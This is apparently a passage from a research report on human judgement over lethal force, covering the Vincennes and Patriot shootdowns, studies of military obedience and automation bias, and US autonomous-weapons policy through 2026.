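| 06:50 | About 6,000 feet, still only the civilian code | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | About 7,000 feet and climbing | An F-14 closing on the ship, though one officer suggests an airliner |
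| 06:52 | 8,400 feet, rising to about 10,000 | An F-14 ignoring warnings, and descending in some operators' memories |
| 06:53 | Above 11,000 feet and climbing | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending through about 7,800 feet, in several memories |

The F-14 label came from a single reading. Aircraft transponders answer a radar query with a code, and one type of code is for military use. An operator saw a military code on a display separate from the main system. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left his equipment reading replies from the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the field, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, colleagues repeated it, and one of them attached the label to the airliner on the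 large screen.

The crew's mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to read it from a small text panel. The petty officer who called out the falling altitude had a panel that would have shown it rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was already sure an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty thought he might also have mixed up range and altitude. Cox (2018), writing as director of the Navy's history office, offers another explanation in *The Fog of War*. The captain asked about the aircraft by an old track number, which the system had by then reassigned to a US Navy jet that really was descending. Fogarty did not adopt that explanation, but he found that one operator's memory of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's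 altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

Captain William Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. He did hesitate, holding off when the aircraft reached 20 nautical miles, the range at which he had planned to fire. When an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. His adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on the panel in front of him but didn't. The adviser later admitted that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

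Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had heard, but might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Of the two senior officers who endorsed the report, General George Crist thought the false reports of a descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe thought they were unlikely to have been decisive. Nobody was held culpable. The Secretary of Defense said an administrative censure in the case should be withdrawn, and Rogers later received the Legion of Merit.

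The *Vincennes* crew trusted one another over the Aegis system, which was largely right, so it is misleading to describe the incident simply as people trusting a machine too much. Misplaced trust in Aegis did occur on the frigate USS *Sides*. Her captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing steadily with no emissions typical of a fighter and judged it to be an airliner. But he assumed that the cruiser's more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture, Cox writes, so he kept his assessment to himself.

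The tapes also improved the quality of the record. Before the inquiry, Crowe had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several witnesses who sincerely but wrongly reported that the plane was descending.

### The Patriot batteries and a ridge in Afghanistan

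In the best-documented Patriot shootdown of the 2003 Iraq war, the display misidentified a British Tornado as a missile. Late on 22 March, the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles began to track it. The symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at the crew. The crew queried the track's transponder and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

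The British inquiry named several causes. The criteria programmed into the system for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too wide and the Tornado's transponder had failed, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004). The airmen had thought the transponder was working, according to FlightGlobal (2004). Vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so its newly trained operators were in "autonomous mode", according to another FlightGlobal report. This meant the battery was working without its normal links to other units, but people still made the decision to fire. US investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and were not negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

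On 2 April a Patriot also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004).

To refuse, a soldier in the Tornado battery would have needed a reason to doubt the symbol. The silent transponder seemed to confirm it, and without the missing communications equipment the crew could not reach people who might have known better. Those who wrote the criteria and those who sent the battery to war without that equipment could most easily have prevented the shot.

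Human observers can also all be wrong at once. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) says he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

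Ramos argues from this that armies should not let machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because machines compute and cannot judge. The episode does little to support that argument, since human judgement failed. He concedes that software which flagged contradictions in his information might have changed the outcome. The story does support his point about responsibility, because everyone knew at once who had made the decision. The account is one man's recollection, written 17 years later in an essay arguing for a position, though he had little reason to invent a story that reflects badly on himself.

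### What the refusals have in common

The time an officer had matters less in these cases than what he expected to happen if he waited. Xu had two days before his troops were due in Beijing, but Petrov had about five minutes and Rogers almost four. Rogers believed that every second brought an attacker closer to his ship, which was already under fire. Xu and Thompson risked punishment, and Thompson also risked a gunfight with his own side, but neither thought that holding back would get his own men killed.

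Independent information seems to have mattered more. Thompson saw the ditch, Arkhipov saw the signals, and Petrov had his own idea of what a real first strike would look like. The *Vincennes* crew heard "F-14" from many people, but they were largely repeating one operator's reading. Ramos's snipers may likewise have seen what the intercepts had led them to expect. Carlson had independent information and reached the right answer, yet deferred to a better machine. Researchers who study automation bias try to reproduce that kind of deference in the laboratory.

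Rank or role helped officers act on their objections or doubts. Xu was a general, Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff, and judging alarms was Petrov's job. Thompson had little rank, but he had an armed helicopter and a separate chain of command. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" couldn't stop the launch.

None of these refusals is good evidence for a rule that nobody may fire until a second person consents, though such a rule may well be wise. The popular story about B-59 also suggests this rule, but Arkhipov's veto is doubtful. Xu's army marched without him. Petrov came closest to having a veto, because the warning had to pass through him before it reached his superiors as a confirmed attack.

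### The cases that leave no trace

These people are famous partly because they turned out to be right, or because later opinion sided with them. The National Security Archive page that quotes Petrov also describes an earlier American false alarm, which radar and satellite reports exposed, and three more in the following weeks. Hardly anyone remembers the officers who dealt with those. Ordinary compliance with lawful orders leaves even less of a public record, and an officer who wrongly refuses a lawful order is more likely to have it noted in a personnel file than to become widely known.

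Mistaken restraint is noticed when it causes a disaster. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired on the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Her crew did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. The navy relieved and reprimanded her captain, and commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the things on Rogers's mind a year later. Someone who studied only the *Stark* would conclude that officers should doubt their alarms less, the opposite of what Petrov's case alone would suggest.

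To settle the question, a researcher would need to know how many officers received comparable alarms or orders, how many of them doubted or refused, and how often they were right. No armed force publishes these figures, and neither case histories nor law reports can supply them. Case histories are still useful for tracing how a mistaken view of a situation forms and for showing the negative consequences of a refusal.

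Comparative research on armies facing mass protest avoids part of this problem, because it includes armies that obeyed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared more than 300 violent and nonviolent campaigns and found that large nonviolent movements were more likely to win over members of the security forces. This is likely in part because soldiers facing a big and varied crowd may have relatives or neighbours in it. Sharon Erickson Nepstad's *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013) compared Egypt, where troops sided with the protesters, with Bahrain, where they stayed loyal to the regime, and Syria, where the army split. It emphasised whether the military benefited from the regime and whether soldiers thought the regime was about to fall. Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) emphasises the army's internal cohesion,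 its use of conscripts and the generals' view of the regime's legitimacy.

On these accounts, defection depends heavily on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. A soldier who refuses alone faces a court-martial, but if his whole division refuses with him, the government may fall. The argument that soldiers act as a check on rulers also draws on this research. But the research covers the behaviour of armies, and its data mostly leave out individual decisions of conscience. Such a comparison counts China in 1989 as a country whose army obeyed, whatever individual officers did.

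## Surveys and experiments on obedience and trust in machines

Unlike case histories, surveys and experiments count the people who obeyed as well as those who refused. They are fairly good at identifying conditions that make people more likely to refuse. But because participants don't risk a court-martial and nobody dies, they are poor at predicting how many soldiers would refuse a real order.

### What service members say they would do

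In 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US service members. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% of them understood their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if a superior ordered otherwise. According to The College Fix's *UMass scholars ponder legality of Trump military orders*, 9% would obey any order. The lab first released its results in August, three months before six members of Congress published a video on illegal orders, so the answers can't be a reaction to the dispute over it.

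Just over 40% of respondents also gave specific examples of when they would disobey, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025). The most common was harming civilians, which 26% of respondents mentioned without prompting. Another 15% mentioned other violations, such as torturing prisoners or harming US troops.

These answers are reassuring about flagrant crimes, but the poll doesn't show how many of the 26% would recognise the example they gave if it reached them as a map reference labelled "command post". In an article that Minnesota Lawyer (2025) reprinted, the researchers note that troops are conditioned to obey and are not trained in legal nuances. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, says that whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question".

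Surveys of officers about military AI mostly ask whether they would trust it or serve alongside it. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military draws its generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a hypothetical system to see which ones change people's answers. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reported that officers generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal adversary. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness, and regulatory oversight. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) uses an experiment from the same month to examine trust in AI for strategic decisions.

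In the Modern War Institute's edition of *Trust but verify*, Lushenko warns that distrust can make a new capability underdeliver, for example by prolonging the approval of targets. That delay is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving war. However, approval would also take longer if officers were checking the targets properly, so a commander cannot judge from a measure of trust alone whether officers trust the capability too little.

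Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019 to examine how the risks and benefits they saw in autonomous weapons affected their willingness to deploy alongside such weapons. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, also draw on a survey of the academy's cadets, and argue that their views matter because this generation will be the first to deploy such systems systematically. But the 2019 answers predate most of the wartime use of AI that a cadet would now have in mind. Willingness to deploy with a machine also differs from willingness to overrule it, since an officer who is happy to serve beside an autonomous weapon may still watch it closely, and one who dislikes the idea may approve its suggestions at the end of a long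 shift.

People probably refuse unlawful orders less often than they say they would in surveys. Survey respondents are told that the order is unlawful, whereas a soldier has to work that out. Respondents also have no commander waiting for an answer, and they don't risk their careers by saying they would refuse.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram measured a gap between how people predict they would respond to orders and how people actually respond. In his experiments, a man in a laboratory coat told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The volunteers didn't know that the shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. Milgram also described the procedure to 110 people, including psychiatrists and students, and asked what they would do, as he recounts in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). All of them predicted that they would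 stop before the end, but 65% of the volunteers in his baseline experiment continued to the strongest shock. The two groups were made up of different people, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by sampling.

### Orders to hurt someone

*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared obedience in 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of another person's hand. In each of two runs, the experimenter gave 80 orders to shock that person and 40 orders not to. Participants could obey or disobey each order by pressing one of two buttons, and they earned €0.05 for every shock they gave. The person receiving the shocks was working with the researchers and felt no pain, although the current made the hand twitch visibly.

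The cadets disobeyed less often than the civilians. Fewer of them were in the group the researchers call ultra-prosocial, and none behaved antisocially. Cadets who often disobeyed gave moral and educational reasons and also reported guilt and sadness.

In pilot tests nobody disobeyed in the scanner, apparently because participants thought disobeying would spoil the study. The researchers therefore told participants that they were not obliged to follow the instructions and that the decision was ultimately theirs, which made disobedience easier than it would be in an army. Even so, the cadets obeyed more than civilians did.

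Money may explain part of the difference. Belgian cadets are not allowed to earn extra income during working hours, so the researchers gave each cadet's earnings to a charity or association the cadet chose. Each shock therefore raised a few cents for a good cause, which might have made the order seem less objectionable. The experimenter had no rank and the cadets wore civilian clothes, so the study provides little evidence of how they would respond to a real superior.

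One possible reason for greater obedience is that military life weakens the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, with pairs of people who took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent pressed a key to give the victim a real, painful shock or withhold it, sometimes freely and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. A tone followed after a fraction of a second, and the agent estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they have acted voluntarily, so researchers use these estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

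The 39 civilian students perceived longer delays under orders than when they chose freely, a moderate effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. The 38 first-year officer cadets showed no reliable difference. It didn't matter whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders. A follow-up found no difference among 28 other first-year cadets or 27 privates, but 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training responded much as the civilians had.

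Caspar and colleagues conclude that people used to taking orders feel less agency even when they are free to choose, and that training officers to be accountable may restore it. The delay estimates don't fully support this. The researchers scored each estimate against that person's own average, which removes differences in overall level between people. The scores show that junior personnel felt about as much agency when following orders as when choosing freely, but they can't show whether that level was low or high.

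Recordings of brain activity give the researchers' interpretation some support. The senior cadets had a stronger brain response than the privates to the tone that followed each key press, whether or not they were acting on orders. But the senior cadets also had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate. The study compared different people rather than following the same people through training. Disobedience was also too rare for the researchers to test whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse orders.

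*Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested whether a commander's sense of agency rises as a subordinate's falls, as it might if responsibility passed up the chain of command along with obedience. The experiment added a "commander" who told the agent to shock the victim. The agents' sense of agency fell when they acted under orders, but the commanders' fell too. The law can hold both people responsible even if neither feels fully responsible, but their consciences are then less likely to restrain them.

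### Distance from the victim and from the commander

Milgram also varied how close the volunteer was to the victim and to the experimenter. *Obedience to Authority* gives these results, mostly from groups of about 40 volunteers.

| Arrangement | Share giving the maximum shock |
| --- | --- |
| The victim is in another room and only pounds on the wall | 65% |
| The volunteer can hear the victim's protests | 62.5% |
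| The victim is in the same room | 40% |
| The volunteer must press the victim's hand onto the shock plate | 30% |
| The victim is in another room, and the experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 20% |

The telephone result suggests that distance from the person giving the orders makes disobedience easier. This complicates the argument, which commentators often base on the first four results, that remote warfare makes killing easier. A captain at a console may be a thousand kilometres from both the building and the major. Some volunteers on the telephone also told the experimenter that they were raising the voltage when they were giving the weakest shock. A commander who only hears "done" over the radio may never learn of similar disobedience. Software that records every keystroke would probably prevent this deception and reduce the effect of the commander's distance.

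The telephone result may transfer poorly to an army, because a major who leaves the room can still have a captain court-martialled, while Milgram's experimenter lost most of his power when he left. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), also reported that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. The direction of the distance effects is therefore more credible than the exact percentages.

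### When the machine gives bad advice

Until recently, most experiments on automation bias in military tasks used civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

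Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants were told either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested.

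In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

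Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and infer that people dismissed good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. This result deserves less weight because the analysis seems to include all the easier trials with AI advice, although the paper says it covered trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 such trials, close to the 516 the paper counts. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer when the AI agreed therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

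The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. Perhaps cadets resisted bad advice simply because they could do the task. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets were mostly men, all studied at one American academy, and took the test three years after the public, when chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues credit military education but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

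The experiment measured only whether people accepted a wrong answer, so it could not test whether they noticed information missing from the system's output, such as the clinic next to the captain's target.

The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that more knowledge teaches them its limits.

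That is plausible, but the evidence for the top of the curve is thin, since only 25 participants answered both of the study's AI knowledge questions correctly. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with more background may differ in other ways. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because the AI's advice was often right.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a simulated drone campaign. In about five seconds, participants saw eight aerial images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared unmarked. Participants said whether it contained enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of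 children and of the devastation after a drone strike. The robot's answers were random, but it told participants only that it could make mistakes.

When the robot contradicted them, 135 students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and 423 adults online did so 67.3% of the time. The students' first answers were 72.1% accurate overall, but their answers after the robot disagreed were only 53.8% accurate. For the online group, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A physically present robot had no more influence than one on a screen. Replacing the humanoid with a plain machine that answered in a text box reduced reversals only slightly, to 65.1%. People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's advice.

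Part of the difference from the West Point result comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues' percentages cover only cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant. The West Point figure for wrong advice appears to include trials in which the cadet and the AI had made the same mistake, so there was nothing to switch. The tasks also differed in that the cadets could look at the wings again, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a mark they had seen for less than a second. On average, they also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, so their deference was understandable, though mistaken.

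Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military targeting. Their experiments also had no human adviser, so they don't show that people defer more to a machine than to a confident stranger. Cadets at West Point changed their answers about as often after AI advice (6.5% of the time) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1%).

People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decision-making in a military setting, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly. But these are people's accounts of their own reasoning, and Holbrook's participants might have described themselves the same way. Scepticism about a machine's ethics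 would also be little help to the captain, because her program gives her a label and no moral advice.

### Two kinds of doubt

The Belgian cadets disobeyed a person less often than civilians did, and the American cadets were less likely than civilians to accept bad advice from a machine. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but their results are compatible, since a good military education might well teach people both to carry out orders and to check data.

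But the habit of checking may not help the captain once the major has given an order based on the program's label, and none of these experiments tested this. A useful experiment would give officers the same wrong label twice, once directly from the software and once in an order from a superior who had relied on it, and compare how often they objected.

### Which conditions improve checking

Training has the best support, but the evidence is indirect. West Point cadets, who take courses in both warfighting and AI, did better than the public. To show that the courses caused the difference, researchers would have to assign some cadets to take them and others to wait. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire if it gives people confidence without teaching them how systems fail.

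People who can do the task without the machine also seem less likely to defer to it. In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Holbrook's participants were less likely to defer to the machine when their first answer had been correct. These are correlations too, but they support keeping operators practised at reading the footage themselves.

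The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but only 4.6% when told that it was still undergoing testing. The public made almost no distinction. Participants received these descriptions at random, so the effect of the descriptions is better evidence of cause than the comparison between cadets and civilians. It shows that trained people can take a warning into account, but not that they will catch a well-tested system's rare mistakes.

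Reliable systems may make those mistakes harder to catch, because a captain whose program is almost always right gets little practice at spotting its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Extra time helps only if people have something to examine. Holbrook's participants could look at the image for as long as they liked, but the mark they needed had disappeared, and most still deferred to the robot. They had also committed to an answer before hearing the robot's opinion, a safeguard that people often propose. Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as requiring a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but it was about planning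 healthy meals, and they didn't test the measures in their own drone task.

In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti favour designs that make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations can help, but those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the captain, a link to the original footage would probably be more useful than a paragraph about why the program chose the building.

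The evidence for a second reviewer is the least relevant, since none of these experiments tested whether a second person catches a machine's error. Milgram found that when two other "teachers", both actors, refused to continue, only 10% of volunteers went on to the maximum shock. A colleague who openly dissents can clearly make refusal easier. But a reviewer who looks at the same label on the same screen may agree with it, as sailors on the *Vincennes* repeated one operator's identification of an aircraft as an F-14. The second reviewer needs separate information, or should at least have to reach a view before hearing the first reviewer's.

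The Belgian pilot tests suggest a simpler measure: telling people explicitly that they may refuse. The researchers added this statement because nobody was disobeying, and some participants in the main study then did. They did not run a proper comparison with and without it. An army could not tell soldiers that all orders are optional, but it could tell operators before each shift that they may stop a strike if the footage contradicts the label. Armed forces could test this and the other measures by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many each crew catches.

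## Military doctrine on human judgement over force

An operator's freedom to stop a strike depends partly on her armed force's written policy. The fullest public policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense has applied to autonomy in weapons since 2012. It places far more duties on the officials who develop and approve these weapons than on the people who operate them, and it does not require anyone to approve each shot.

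### The Directive in 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the original directive on autonomy in weapons systems in November 2012, and a later deputy, Kathleen Hicks, signed a revision in January 2023. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense agreed that it set no major new limits. Both versions require weapons to be designed so that operators and their commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

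The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires an operator who selects a group of targets for a semi-autonomous weapon to choose a particular group, such as a certain formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a given model. Within that limit, the weapon may find, track and rank targets and time the shot. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target.

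Autonomous weapons need a senior review unless they fall under an exemption. The table applies the 2023 rules to some invented examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
| --- | --- |
| A drone that attacks only the tank its pilot picked | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No |
| A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking an uncrewed boat | No, under an exemption added in 2023 |
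| A jammer that picks enemy radars by itself and destroys nothing | No |
| A drone that searches a valley for armoured vehicles and attacks them | Yes |
| A supervised gun that picks out people approaching a base | Yes |

As the last row implies, the Directive doesn't ban weapons that select human beings. It only denies them the exemption for defensive systems.

In a senior review, three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.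 If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon may need both approvals again.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted the legal review from this waiver power. The 2023 text drops that exemption, but a separate clause still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, so they probably must do so even when the senior review is waived.

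The 2023 revision also dropped an explicit rule about lost communications. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could skip senior review only if it was designed so that it could not choose its own targets after losing its link. The change may make little practical difference, because a drone designed to choose targets after losing its link would probably count as having an autonomous mode and so still need senior review.

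Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who tries to fool it, and look for unexpected behaviour. Before the weapon is fielded, they must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct such behaviour. The services must certify that operators are trained, and someone must keep monitoring the weapon in use. In 2012 these measures had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but since 2023 they have only had to provide "sufficient confidence". The newer standard is weaker but more honest, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

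The Directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and it binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The Directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and the captain's target-nomination program is probably one of these. If the same software were built into a weapon, the rules would cover its function of suggesting targets.

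*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing that gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, also calls the Directive's scope insufficient for current AI. The CSIS proposal would bring the captain's program under the testing rules but wouldn't necessarily give her more time or better footage.

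### Why "appropriate levels" does not mean approving each shot

The Directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that choose their own targets. "Appropriate" judgement therefore can't always mean a human decision on each target, because no autonomous weapon could then pass the review. A weapon needn't request more input from an operator if it can finish its attack within the intended time and area, but otherwise it must request input or stop.

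The human judgement can therefore come earlier. In an August 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on these weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. According to a 2016 American statement cited by Just Security, the term is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the environment.

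Suppose the major sends a drone to hunt armoured vehicles in a valley for two hours. He has chosen the area, the period and the target profile, and has checked that civilians left the valley last week. The captain activates the drone, and forty minutes later it destroys a vehicle that neither of them has seen. If the senior officials had approved the weapon for this kind of mission and the major took proper care, he and the captain have complied with the Directive. Two hours might be too long over a town full of tractors, but the Directive contains no test for deciding that. The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to add clarity.

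Flexibility is sensible in missile defence, because a crew facing twenty incoming missiles can't approve each shot separately. But the Directive already treats missile defence separately, through its exemptions, so the example does little to justify an equally flexible standard for attacking a building when there is an hour to decide.

In practice, senior reviewers decide what "appropriate" means, and outsiders can't see how. Their review is the Pentagon's strictest check on autonomous weapons, but in March 2019, more than six years after it was introduced, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In 2023 an official said that the process had started but that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

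### The changes of 2026

In a January memo on AI strategy, the Pentagon announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that this memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement, but quotes no passage that repeals it. Five months later the president ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive, which implies that it was still in force. The memo pushes for speed and omits the human-judgement standard, which may change what officials prioritise but doesn't cancel a formal directive.

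The priorities seem to affect practice. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials involved said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 tenets on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody will be able to tell operators how often their systems are wrong. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the tenets are guidance rather than rules.

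The US forces' joint targeting doctrine, their official procedure for choosing what to attack, changed in April without public announcement. The document isn't published, so the public evidence for its wording is a June Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with those "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

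In the terms used earlier, this would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A captain who only monitors strikes must notice an error and act in time to stop one, rather than just withhold approval. However, the chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It was published weeks after the Pentagon announced an inquiry into a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and includes new material on reducing civilian harm.

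When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may be largely true of current practice, as Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. But the ship-defence guns and Patriot batteries described earlier can select and engage targets in their automatic modes, so the statement is accurate only if the official doesn't count them as AI or doesn't count firing them as a critical decision. The Directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could change the practice without breaking its own policy.

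President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It calls for AI that people can steer and control, but does not mention human judgement over the use of force. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is compatible with a human who only watches. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals* who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The definition therefore excludes software and unlawful objectives.

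Commentators have read the memorandum in opposite ways. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC says it pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of more caution. Both have a point, because the memorandum increases the government's control over its AI suppliers while pressing the armed forces to adopt their products faster. Neither change gives the captain a better opportunity to question a target.

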